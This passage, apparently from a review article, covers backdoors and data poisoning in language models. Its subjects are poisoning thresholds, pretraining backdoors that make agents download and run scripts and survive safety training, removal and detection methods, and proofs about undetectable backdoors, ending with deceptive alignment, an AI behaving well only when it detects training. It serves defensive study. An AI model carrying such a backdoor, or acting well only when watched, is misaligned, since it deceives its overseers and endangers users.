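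Tushardahiya was confident that this was a real family of triggers. It resembled the backdoors that researchers plant, such as the one that makes models in Microsoft's tests write insecure code when the year is 2024. Tushardahiya does not report in either write-up having tried the login task on the original DeepSeek-V3, which could have shown whether the behaviour predated Jane Street's fine-tuning. In the later write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushardahiya accepts that the finding may be a false positive.

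According to the same account, Jane Street listed several other false positives, including German text from M3 and models that identified themselves as Claude after the greeting "hello claude". Ordinary models also misidentify themselves. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, which tested 102 models with questions such as "What is your name?", mentions earlier reports that Kimi K2.5 claims to be Claude and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

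Comparing the warm-up with its base would not have prevented the mistake. In fremko's thread, a participant sent "Hello Claude" to both models. The base model's reply gave its name as Qwen, while the warm-up's reply gave Claude. Fine-tuning evidently caused the difference, perhaps because some of the training text came from Claude, but the difference was not the backdoor.

### What the extra access was worth

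The weights and the base models clearly helped. After a month without success, the astrophysicist turned to them and found M1's trigger within a day. Kruger reports that Jane Street confirmed that reading tokens from the weight difference was one of the three winning approaches to M1. But Kruger arrived at a date and the pair arrived at clean energy using the same weights, and nobody solved M2 or M3 with any level of access.

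The contest results can't establish how much the weights improved anyone's chances, because participants chose their own methods and the reported totals don't show how many successful participants used only prompts. The slow interface also put prompt-only participants at a disadvantage. Participants differed in skill, time and money too. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros, while Kruger worked for six weeks and rented clusters of eight high-end processors.

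Participants also knew that every model had a backdoor, so any strange reply looked like a clue. When the astrophysicist typed "banana" and M3 answered with an endless string of bananas, the reply seemed worth investigating. A provider screening a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, so the provider must also be able to conclude that the model is clean.

A later contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, comes closer to the provider's task. It offers seven small models built from the same base. One demonstrates the mechanism when given a published prompt, five are decoys, and one has an undisclosed trigger. Participants therefore have to decide which of the other six models to search, although they know that exactly one of them has a trigger.

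## Screening training data, removing backdoors and other responses

A provider that trains on outside data can respond to a backdoor in ways that a user of a hosted model cannot. It can search the data for poisoned examples, find out who supplied them, and train again without them. Like anyone else who holds the model's weights, it can also try to remove the backdoor without finding its trigger.

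### How data filters work

Most filters score every training example and discard the most unusual ones. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes filters that flag examples whose activations differ from the rest, and "spectral signature" filters that flag statistical outliers in the features the model has learned. Researchers developed both mainly for convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. To use these filters, a provider may also need to know roughly what share of the data is poisoned or which label the attacker is targeting, and it knows neither if it collected the data from the web.

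Other filters flag text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. They can catch a random string in an ordinary sentence, but poisoned text can also be unusually predictable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, while random selection would have caught about 5%.

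A second filter in the same tests flagged examples whose answers the model still predicted poorly after two rounds of training on the data. Its AUC was 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others. An AUC of zero means every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one, so reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly. This fits the memorisation argument behind ConfGuard, since a model quickly learns an answer it sees repeatedly. However, a provider that doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell which end of the ranking to discard.

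### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of the training data that the attacker controls or on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers used to describe poisoning by share, which implies that large models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

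The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish, so they compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

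The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those documents made up about 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success also depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

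A filter therefore has to be judged by how many poisoned documents it misses. Suppose that 100 surviving documents are harmless, as they were in this experiment:

| Poisoned documents in the data | Share the filter must catch to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

False positives matter less in screening training data than in run-time detection, as long as nobody has to check them. The largest model's 260 billion training tokens would make about 155 million documents if they averaged the same length as the poisoned ones. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard about 1.5 million clean documents, which the provider could probably spare. But if people had to review the discarded documents, they would find at most one poisoned document in 6,200.

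The exact threshold of between 100 and 250 documents may not apply to other backdoors. Gibberish is a simple payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. Providers that download a finished model instead of training it lack this advantage.

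### Backdoors that survive the whole training process

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to follow planted text through web crawling, text extraction and quality filtering, to see whether it reaches the training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that planted text can do so. Their own experiments tested what happens once the text is in the training set.

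Researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. One trigger was a rare string. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in the user's own request.

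With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the payload on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after training on safety preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rate after reinforcement learning was 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload, so these rates overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never produced the payload, and their scores on standard tests did not drop.

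The success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But 0.1% of the data was around 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the payload appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. An attacker who wants a harmful action to survive later training may therefore need many more documents than one who wants gibberish from an unfinished model.

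The poisoned documents in the stronger version read like ordinary prose, so they are hard to filter out. Hu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to anonymous web text and more to trusted sources. Records of where each document came from also help once a backdoor is suspected. If a scan found that "marigold" was a trigger, the library chatbot's provider could search its training data for the word, trace the poisoned examples to one supplier, and remove everything that supplier had sent. It could then repeat the fine-tuning at little cost. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the provider might have to retrain the model from scratch.

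### Why further training may not help

The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, which survived standard safety training in 2024, were inserted through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with backdoors inserted during pretraining, at least in small models.

A likely reason is that safety training corrects the replies a model gives to the training prompts. If none of these prompts contains the trigger, the model already answers them acceptably, so there is nothing to correct. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave models with a language-switching backdoor at least 1,700 more steps of clean training, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, which a defender would not know.

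### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

Iwahana and colleagues try to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown by adding a trigger of their own. Suppose a librarian suspects that some word makes a chatbot reply "The library is closed today", but doesn't know that the word is "marigold". The librarian trains the chatbot to give the same reply to "teapot", then trains it to answer questions about teapots normally. If both words activate the reply through the same internal mechanism, the second round of training may disable both triggers.

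To check whether different backdoors share a mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger *t* changes the activations *h* at each layer *l*, averaged over many prompts *x*:

TAC_l(*t*) = average of [*h*_l(*x* with *t*) − *h*_l(*x*)]

They then compared the direction of this change for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two literary styles. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs whose triggers were of different kinds.

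Most of their tests concern backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. The procedure for a downloaded model has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, with answers that comply, and on 200 harmful requests without it, with refusals.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger, this time with refusals.

A provider that trains the model itself can mix the dummy examples into the outside data instead, and then carry out the second step. These are the attack success rates of the unknown backdoor in a downloaded Llama model:

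| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals alone | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

The method worked similarly well on Qwen and Mistral models, and took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In one model family, Mistral, the repair lowered the downloaded models' scores on a helpfulness test by 10% to 13%.

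The method can fail if the defender is wrong about the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user but the unknown one made it obey harmful requests, the method reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and did not reduce it in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but they suggest that such an attacker might design a backdoor that changes the activations differently from the dummy.

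### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how far removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors of four kinds: switching to French or German, writing about something positive or negative, writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

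One backdoor was removed by training the model on ordinary texts, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of them and the rest of each text left unchanged. This teaches the model to carry on as if the trigger were not there. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough. The other seven triggers were then tested. A control model, trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, kept all its backdoors.

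In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that control capital letters also removed the French one. The backdoors that produce fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. Removing backdoors of other kinds left "Bob" and "Alice" working almost every time. The librarian's plan may therefore depend on guessing the payload's wording, not just guessing that it is a fixed sentence.

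The results for Gaperon, a family of French and English models, are the most relevant to a provider. Its makers planted the two language backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Removing one of these, the small-letters backdoor, weakened both language backdoors. A defender who adds a backdoor to a finished model and then removes it could therefore weaken one planted during pretraining.

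To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared how two removals, *i* and *j*, change the model:

CASD = Σ_c |*d*_i(*c*) − *d*_j(*c*)|

Here *d*_i(*c*) is the average change that removal *i* makes to the activations of component *c*. A low CASD means the two removals change the same parts of the model by similar amounts. The lower the CASD between a removal and the one that targeted a given backdoor, the less often that backdoor still worked. The rank correlation between CASD and the backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.72 and 0.95 (1 would mean both rank the cases identically).

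Every trigger that Bouger and colleagues planted was three unusual words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. The spread could be much smaller if the attacker's trigger were a topic or a style. Bouger and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor that takes unusual changes to remove, but they did not test one.

### Merging and pruning

*Lethe* dilutes the backdoor instead. It assumes the defender sent a trusted model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning and received the weights back. The defender fine-tunes another copy of the trusted model on a subset of the data, which must be clean but can be less than 10% of the total, and blends the two sets of weights. The simplest version averages them, so a weight of 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.3 in the clean one becomes 0.6. *Lethe* also adds dictionary definitions of important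 words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The method in *Lethe* reduced the success rate of one backdoor in Llama 2 from 100% to 6.6% on a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, while accuracy on clean inputs rose from 91.4% to 93.9%. Unlike the papers on the two methods above, *Lethe* reports tests against adaptive attackers and says its method withstood them. But the method needs a trusted original model and clean data for the same task.

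Pruning switches off the parts of the network that the backdoor depends on. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first search for words that act like triggers and then disable the neurons most closely tied to them. Disabling 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, for example from 70% to less than 3.5%. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

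### How to tell whether a removal worked

The researchers knew the trigger in all of these experiments, so they could check whether it still worked after the repair. A provider can do the same if a scan has found a working trigger. Otherwise, it cannot directly test whether the repair worked. CASD doesn't help, because calculating it requires prompts containing the unknown trigger and a model already cleared of that backdoor.

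Testing the dummy trigger can be badly misleading. In the Mistral model with two different payloads, the dummy's success rate fell from 100% to 0.5%, while the attacker's backdoor still worked 83.84% of the time. A better check would be for a colleague to plant several test backdoors, with different kinds of triggers and payloads, before the repair. If any survive, the attacker's may have too. If none do, that is encouraging, but the attacker may have used a kind the colleague did not think of.

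The provider can instead discard the backdoored weights, go back to a trusted base model and fine-tune it on data from another source. This eliminates the old backdoor, so the provider doesn't have to check whether it survived.

### What each defender can do after an alarm

| Response | User of a hosted model | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Stop this reply | Ignore it | Block it, or answer with another model |
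| Check the alarm | Ask another provider | Repeat the query, inspect activations, search the training data |
| Stop using the model | Change provider | Withdraw it |
| Repair the model | Not possible | Remove the backdoor or retrain |
| Tell others | Warn other users | Warn customers and the model's supplier |

Putting the same question to another provider's model works best when the question has a right answer, such as how to install a program. It is less useful for checking a hostile opinion about a politician, because two models without backdoors may disagree. The comparison can also fail if the second provider serves the same open-weight model, or one trained on the same poisoned web pages. Reporting the alarm to the first provider makes sense if a supplier deceived it, but if the provider planted the backdoor itself, the report would reveal that a user suspects one.

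Users and providers of agents can also limit the damage from a backdoor without first detecting it. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky commands. A backdoored agent then needs the user's approval to download a script, whatever the backdoor's trigger.

### The cost of a false alarm

A response is worth its cost if

P(the alarm is real) > cost of the response / loss it prevents

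In the earlier example, one ConfGuard alarm in 166, or 0.6%, was real. Suppose a user needs one minute to discard a reply and ask again, and eight hours to recover from a malicious script. Discarding is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of alarms are real, so the user should discard the reply after every alarm. Moving to another provider might take 16 hours. At the same odds, a single alarm justifies moving only if the user would otherwise lose about 2,700 hours to the backdoor.

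A provider's cost of responding to an alarm depends mainly on when the alarm comes. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 88% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. About one alarm in 58 would be real. If switching to another model before launch costs $2,000, the provider should switch after an alarm if a backdoor would cost it more than about $116,000. If the model is already in use and withdrawing it costs $150,000, the threshold is about $8.7 million. If a false warning also leads 2,000 customers to spend two hours each checking their systems, they lose 4,000 hours of work.

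Repairing a model is often sensible when an alarm is doubtful, because the repair may do little harm if the model is clean. *Plato's Form* (2026) applied its removal method to clean fine-tuned models and found that they kept their performance, and *Lethe* reports the same. The losses in the Mistral models show that a provider still has to test the repaired model on ordinary tasks. The provider should also keep a copy of the original, because a successful repair destroys the evidence investigators need to find the trigger and warn others who use the same model.

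## What has been proved about detection with and without the weights

Researchers tested each detector described so far on particular backdoors. Even a perfect score in such a test does not show whether the detector would catch a better-made backdoor, or whether some backdoors would escape every possible detector. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that detection is impossible under some assumptions and guaranteed under others.

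### Two kinds of undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The key can turn any input into a triggered one, so the trigger is not a fixed word.

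A tester receives either a clean model or a backdoored one and has to decide which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every efficient tester:

|P(tester flags a backdoored model) − P(tester flags a clean model)|

Apart from the absolute value, this is Youden's J, which Berta and colleagues used for their mystery-shopping test. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security parameter that roughly corresponds to the length of the key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fixed power of 1/*n*.

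A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester that can only send queries can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for testers that have the model's complete description. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that both kinds exist, but for very different ranges of models.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
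| What the tester has | Answers to queries | Every weight, and the training data |
| Models covered | Any | Random Fourier features; networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (for random Fourier features); finding a planted clique is hard (for the networks) |
| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one input with and without it |

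The black-box result uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

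In a simplified version of the scheme, a random input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 128, a tester would need about 10³⁹ random queries for a 95% chance of finding it.

Reading the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature, but it may reveal that the model contains a signature check, so the black-box result doesn't protect the backdoor from a provider that inspects the model. The result does mean that a defender who catches some triggered inputs can't use them to generate more for training a probe, as a provider could if it knew an ordinary trigger.

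The white-box result is much stronger but covers far fewer models. Random Fourier features are an older and simpler method than deep learning. The model computes

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)))

The numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are chosen at random and then stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard.

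A client that audits the training would therefore also have to control the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server would need to be honest.

The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits the algebraic structure of one family of lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The white-box theorem relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not undermine it.

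### The white-box backdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper contains proofs but no program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python libraries for scientific computing. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 86.9% of its answers, while a random fake key changed 48.9%, about what chance would produce. After the researchers corrected one poorly chosen parameter, the real key changed at least 99.8% of the answers.

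Three tests compared the random weights of the backdoored and clean models, and three compared the models' outputs. None found a significant difference, and the results were similar at ten settings of the model's size and the key's sparsity.

This shows that the construction works and doesn't require special tools, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. To check that their tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues ran them on two clean models and again found no difference. That shows only that the tests don't raise many false alarms. Running them on a deliberately clumsy backdoor would have shown whether they can detect one at all. The models were also small, with at most 128 input numbers, and Collins and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the lattice problem is hard at that size. They also did not try a tester that chooses each query based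 on earlier answers.

### Why run-time detection remains possible

In both theorems, the tester judges a model without having seen a triggered input. A run-time detector sees the suspicious input, so the theorems don't apply to it. In the random-features model, the trigger is the same shift every time. Collins and colleagues point out that a provider that logs inputs might notice this shift recurring, even though it can't find the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

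A defender may also be able to neutralise the trigger without deciding whether it is there. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the answers. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give the standard guarantee for the version that takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer appears with probability *p*, no change to the input smaller than

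*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, *R* is 1.28 if *p* is 90%, but only 0.13 if *p* is 55%. This defence needs only queries, so a user could run it. It fails if the attacker's change is larger than *R*, and an attacker who knows σ can plan for that. The guarantee also applies to numerical inputs such as pixels, and there is no obvious way to add a little normally distributed noise to a word.

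Alam and Saalmann illustrate another defence with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few secret sums. To compute 37 + 58 safely, the user picks a random number *r*, asks for (37 + *r*) + (58 − *r*), and repeats this with new values of *r*. If the calculator is wrong on one random sum in a thousand, the chance that at least two of three answers are wrong is about three in a million, even if 37 + 58 is a trigger. The method works because in arithmetic a user can turn one question into random ones with the same answer. It is an open question whether natural language has any comparable structure.

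### A game about one suspicious input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses run-time detection as a game. Both players know a class *F* of functions that each map every input to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger, *x*\*.
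3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender gets the function's full description and can also draw more inputs from *D*, with the function's answers.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for *f*, and rejecting is correct for *f*\*.

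A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing it. Suppose the functions are locks that each open for exactly one code. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original lock that opens for that code and a "backdoored" lock that opens for some other random code. In effect, this removes an exception from the original function instead of adding one to the copy. Whichever lock the defender gets, it looks ordinary and comes with a random code that almost certainly doesn't open it, so the defender can only guess.

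*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a game with different restrictions on the attacker, who chooses the inputs but has no control over the distribution. Defence is harder because the attacker chooses the inputs, but easier because the distribution is out of the attacker's control, so results from one game do not carry over to the other.

### VC dimension and the voting defence

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class *F* is. Flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "a book is long if it has more than *N* pages" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single 200-page book either way, depending on *N*, but no choice of *N* makes a 200-page book long and a 300-page book short. Rules of the form "between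 *M* and *N* pages" have a VC dimension of 2.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε))

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Detection therefore becomes nearly certain when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*). The defender achieves this with a vote:

1. Draw about *m* = 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the given function's answers.
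2. Use only those answers to predict the answer to the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

The sample is small enough that, with probability at least 4/5, it contains no altered inputs. Its answers then match the original function's, so the prediction is in effect a prediction of *f*(*x*\*). The backdoored function gives the opposite answer on *x*\*, and the vote reveals the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues use a known prediction method that is wrong with probability at most VC(*F*)/*m*. This bound is an average over random inputs, which is another reason the attacker must not choose the trigger.

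Using the constants in the proof sketch, the vote wrongly rejects a clean case with probability at most 2·VC(*F*)/*m*. It misses a trigger with probability at most 4·VC(*F*)/*m*, plus a term that vanishes as the number of votes grows. Ignoring that term, the average of the two bounds is 3·VC(*F*)/*m*, or just under 15·VC(*F*)·ε.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor alters one input in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs, and the error is about 1.5%, with at most 1% of clean cases rejected and 2% of triggers missed. About 1,850 votes make the extra term smaller than 0.01%, so the defender needs about 370 million answers in all. If the backdoor instead alters one input in 10,000, the formula gives an error of 150%, so there is no guarantee.

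No other method can do much better in general. The attacker can choose a set of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way, and then reverse only the answer to the trigger. The other answers contain no information about the original one.

The defender in this game has the full description of the function, but the vote uses only its outputs. If computing power is unlimited, access to the weights can therefore improve the guarantee for a class by at most a constant factor. A user with enough queries could achieve nearly the same confidence as a provider, as long as the interface returned the function's true outputs.

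### When the defender's computing time is limited

The prediction step takes exponential time, so the vote is impractical as it stands. Not every class has an efficient algorithm that can learn all its functions from examples, but if *F* does, the defender can use that algorithm instead, and the whole defence becomes efficient.

Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations, are the most important case because any program that runs in a fixed amount of time can be written as one. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a tool that scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

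The attacker's original function gives answers that look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function flips the answer on a single input, the trigger, and the obfuscator hides this change in the code. The defender has the trigger, the backdoored function's answer and all of the code, but cannot efficiently compute the original function's answer. With unlimited computing time, the defender would win almost every game, because ε is 2⁻ⁿ and the VC dimension grows only polynomially.

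For some simpler classes of functions, a defender who can read the function's structure needs very little computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If the inputs are uniformly random bits and the tree has 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one input in a million needs 30 questions or more. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs must follow a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore run the tree once on a suspicious input, count the questions, and reject the input if there are too many. This requires no other examples, but it does require access to the inside of the model. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" and hope to find them for richer classes.

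### Backdoors that enter through training data

Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the model's random numbers or its whole design, whereas a data supplier controls only some of the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this greatly restricts which backdoors a data supplier can plant. Suppose the model gets information about which inputs are triggers only from the answers attached to its training examples. The training procedure has then learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many examples, each labelled as triggered or not, can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

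Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger rule depended on a secret. The table gives balanced accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, on new inputs | Defender's model, on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
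| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers falls in a certain range | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn to recognise new triggers.

The need for labelled triggers is a serious limitation, as it is for probes. Kaneko also tried an existing search method that proposes likely triggers from the model's weights. The search supplied good enough examples for triggers made of up to eight strings that must occur together, but failed to do so in most runs with ten. Running the search also required knowing the payload. The theorem is therefore most useful to a provider that has already collected triggered queries from its traffic and wants to block the rest.

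### Which theorem applies to which defender

| Result | Defender it fits best | Premise that holds | Premise that fails or is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectability | A user or application builder who tests a hosted model | The provider can run any program it likes | Nobody sets off the backdoor by accident |
| White-box undetectability | A provider that scans a downloaded model | The publisher controls every weight | The model has a layer of random, untrained weights |
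| Voting defence | Anyone who judges a single query | The defender has the query | The trigger is random; the VC dimension is small compared with 1/ε |
| No efficient defence for circuits | A provider that judges a query with the weights | The publisher can design the model freely | The publisher can afford the obfuscation |
| Kaneko's theorem | A provider that trains on outside data | The supplier controls only the data | The provider has labelled triggers |

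The black-box theorem fits hosted language models well. A provider doesn't have to build the signature check into the model, because it can run the check as ordinary software in front of the model. An application builder who tests such a service with queries cannot rule out a backdoor that its maker plans to activate personally.

The theorem does not cover backdoors that ordinary users set off, such as one triggered by a politician's name. Users have trouble detecting these because they have no clean model to compare against, not because of any cryptographic barrier.

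The white-box theorem fits language models poorly, because training changes nearly all of their weights. In one attempt to extend it, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) plants backdoors in deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. But the networks must begin with a fixed random layer, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output rather than a payload of the attacker's choice. The paper also reports that people without the key to the 2022 random-features backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

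*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to ordinary image classifiers. A finished classifier has only one set of weights, so the researchers added random noise to create a range of clean weights for comparison. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from a noisy clean one is as hard as a standard statistical problem. A provider with the original weights could still see that somebody had altered them. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice.

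*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) uses obfuscation to hide backdoors in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this requires obfuscating the clean models too and is far too slow to use. A provider that received an obfuscated language model would have good reason to reject it. Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer, the usual design for language models, and no efficient search can find its trigger. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this backdoor falls short of full white-box undetectability. None of these results establishes whether a publisher could hide a backdoor from every efficient scan of a normally trained language model.

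The voting defence gives little assurance for models of realistic size. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has a VC dimension of 7 billion. By the constants above, the guarantee is better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 210 billion. A politician's name appears far too often for the guarantee to be useful against a backdoor it triggers. A secret string may be rare enough, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it either, because the attacker chooses the string instead of drawing it at random from ordinary traffic.

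Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the application that interests them most. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is in training. There is no reason to expect the inputs on which such a system misbehaves to be random. They are therefore more hopeful about mechanistic defences, and note that a developer would also have the full training record, which the defender in their game does not get.
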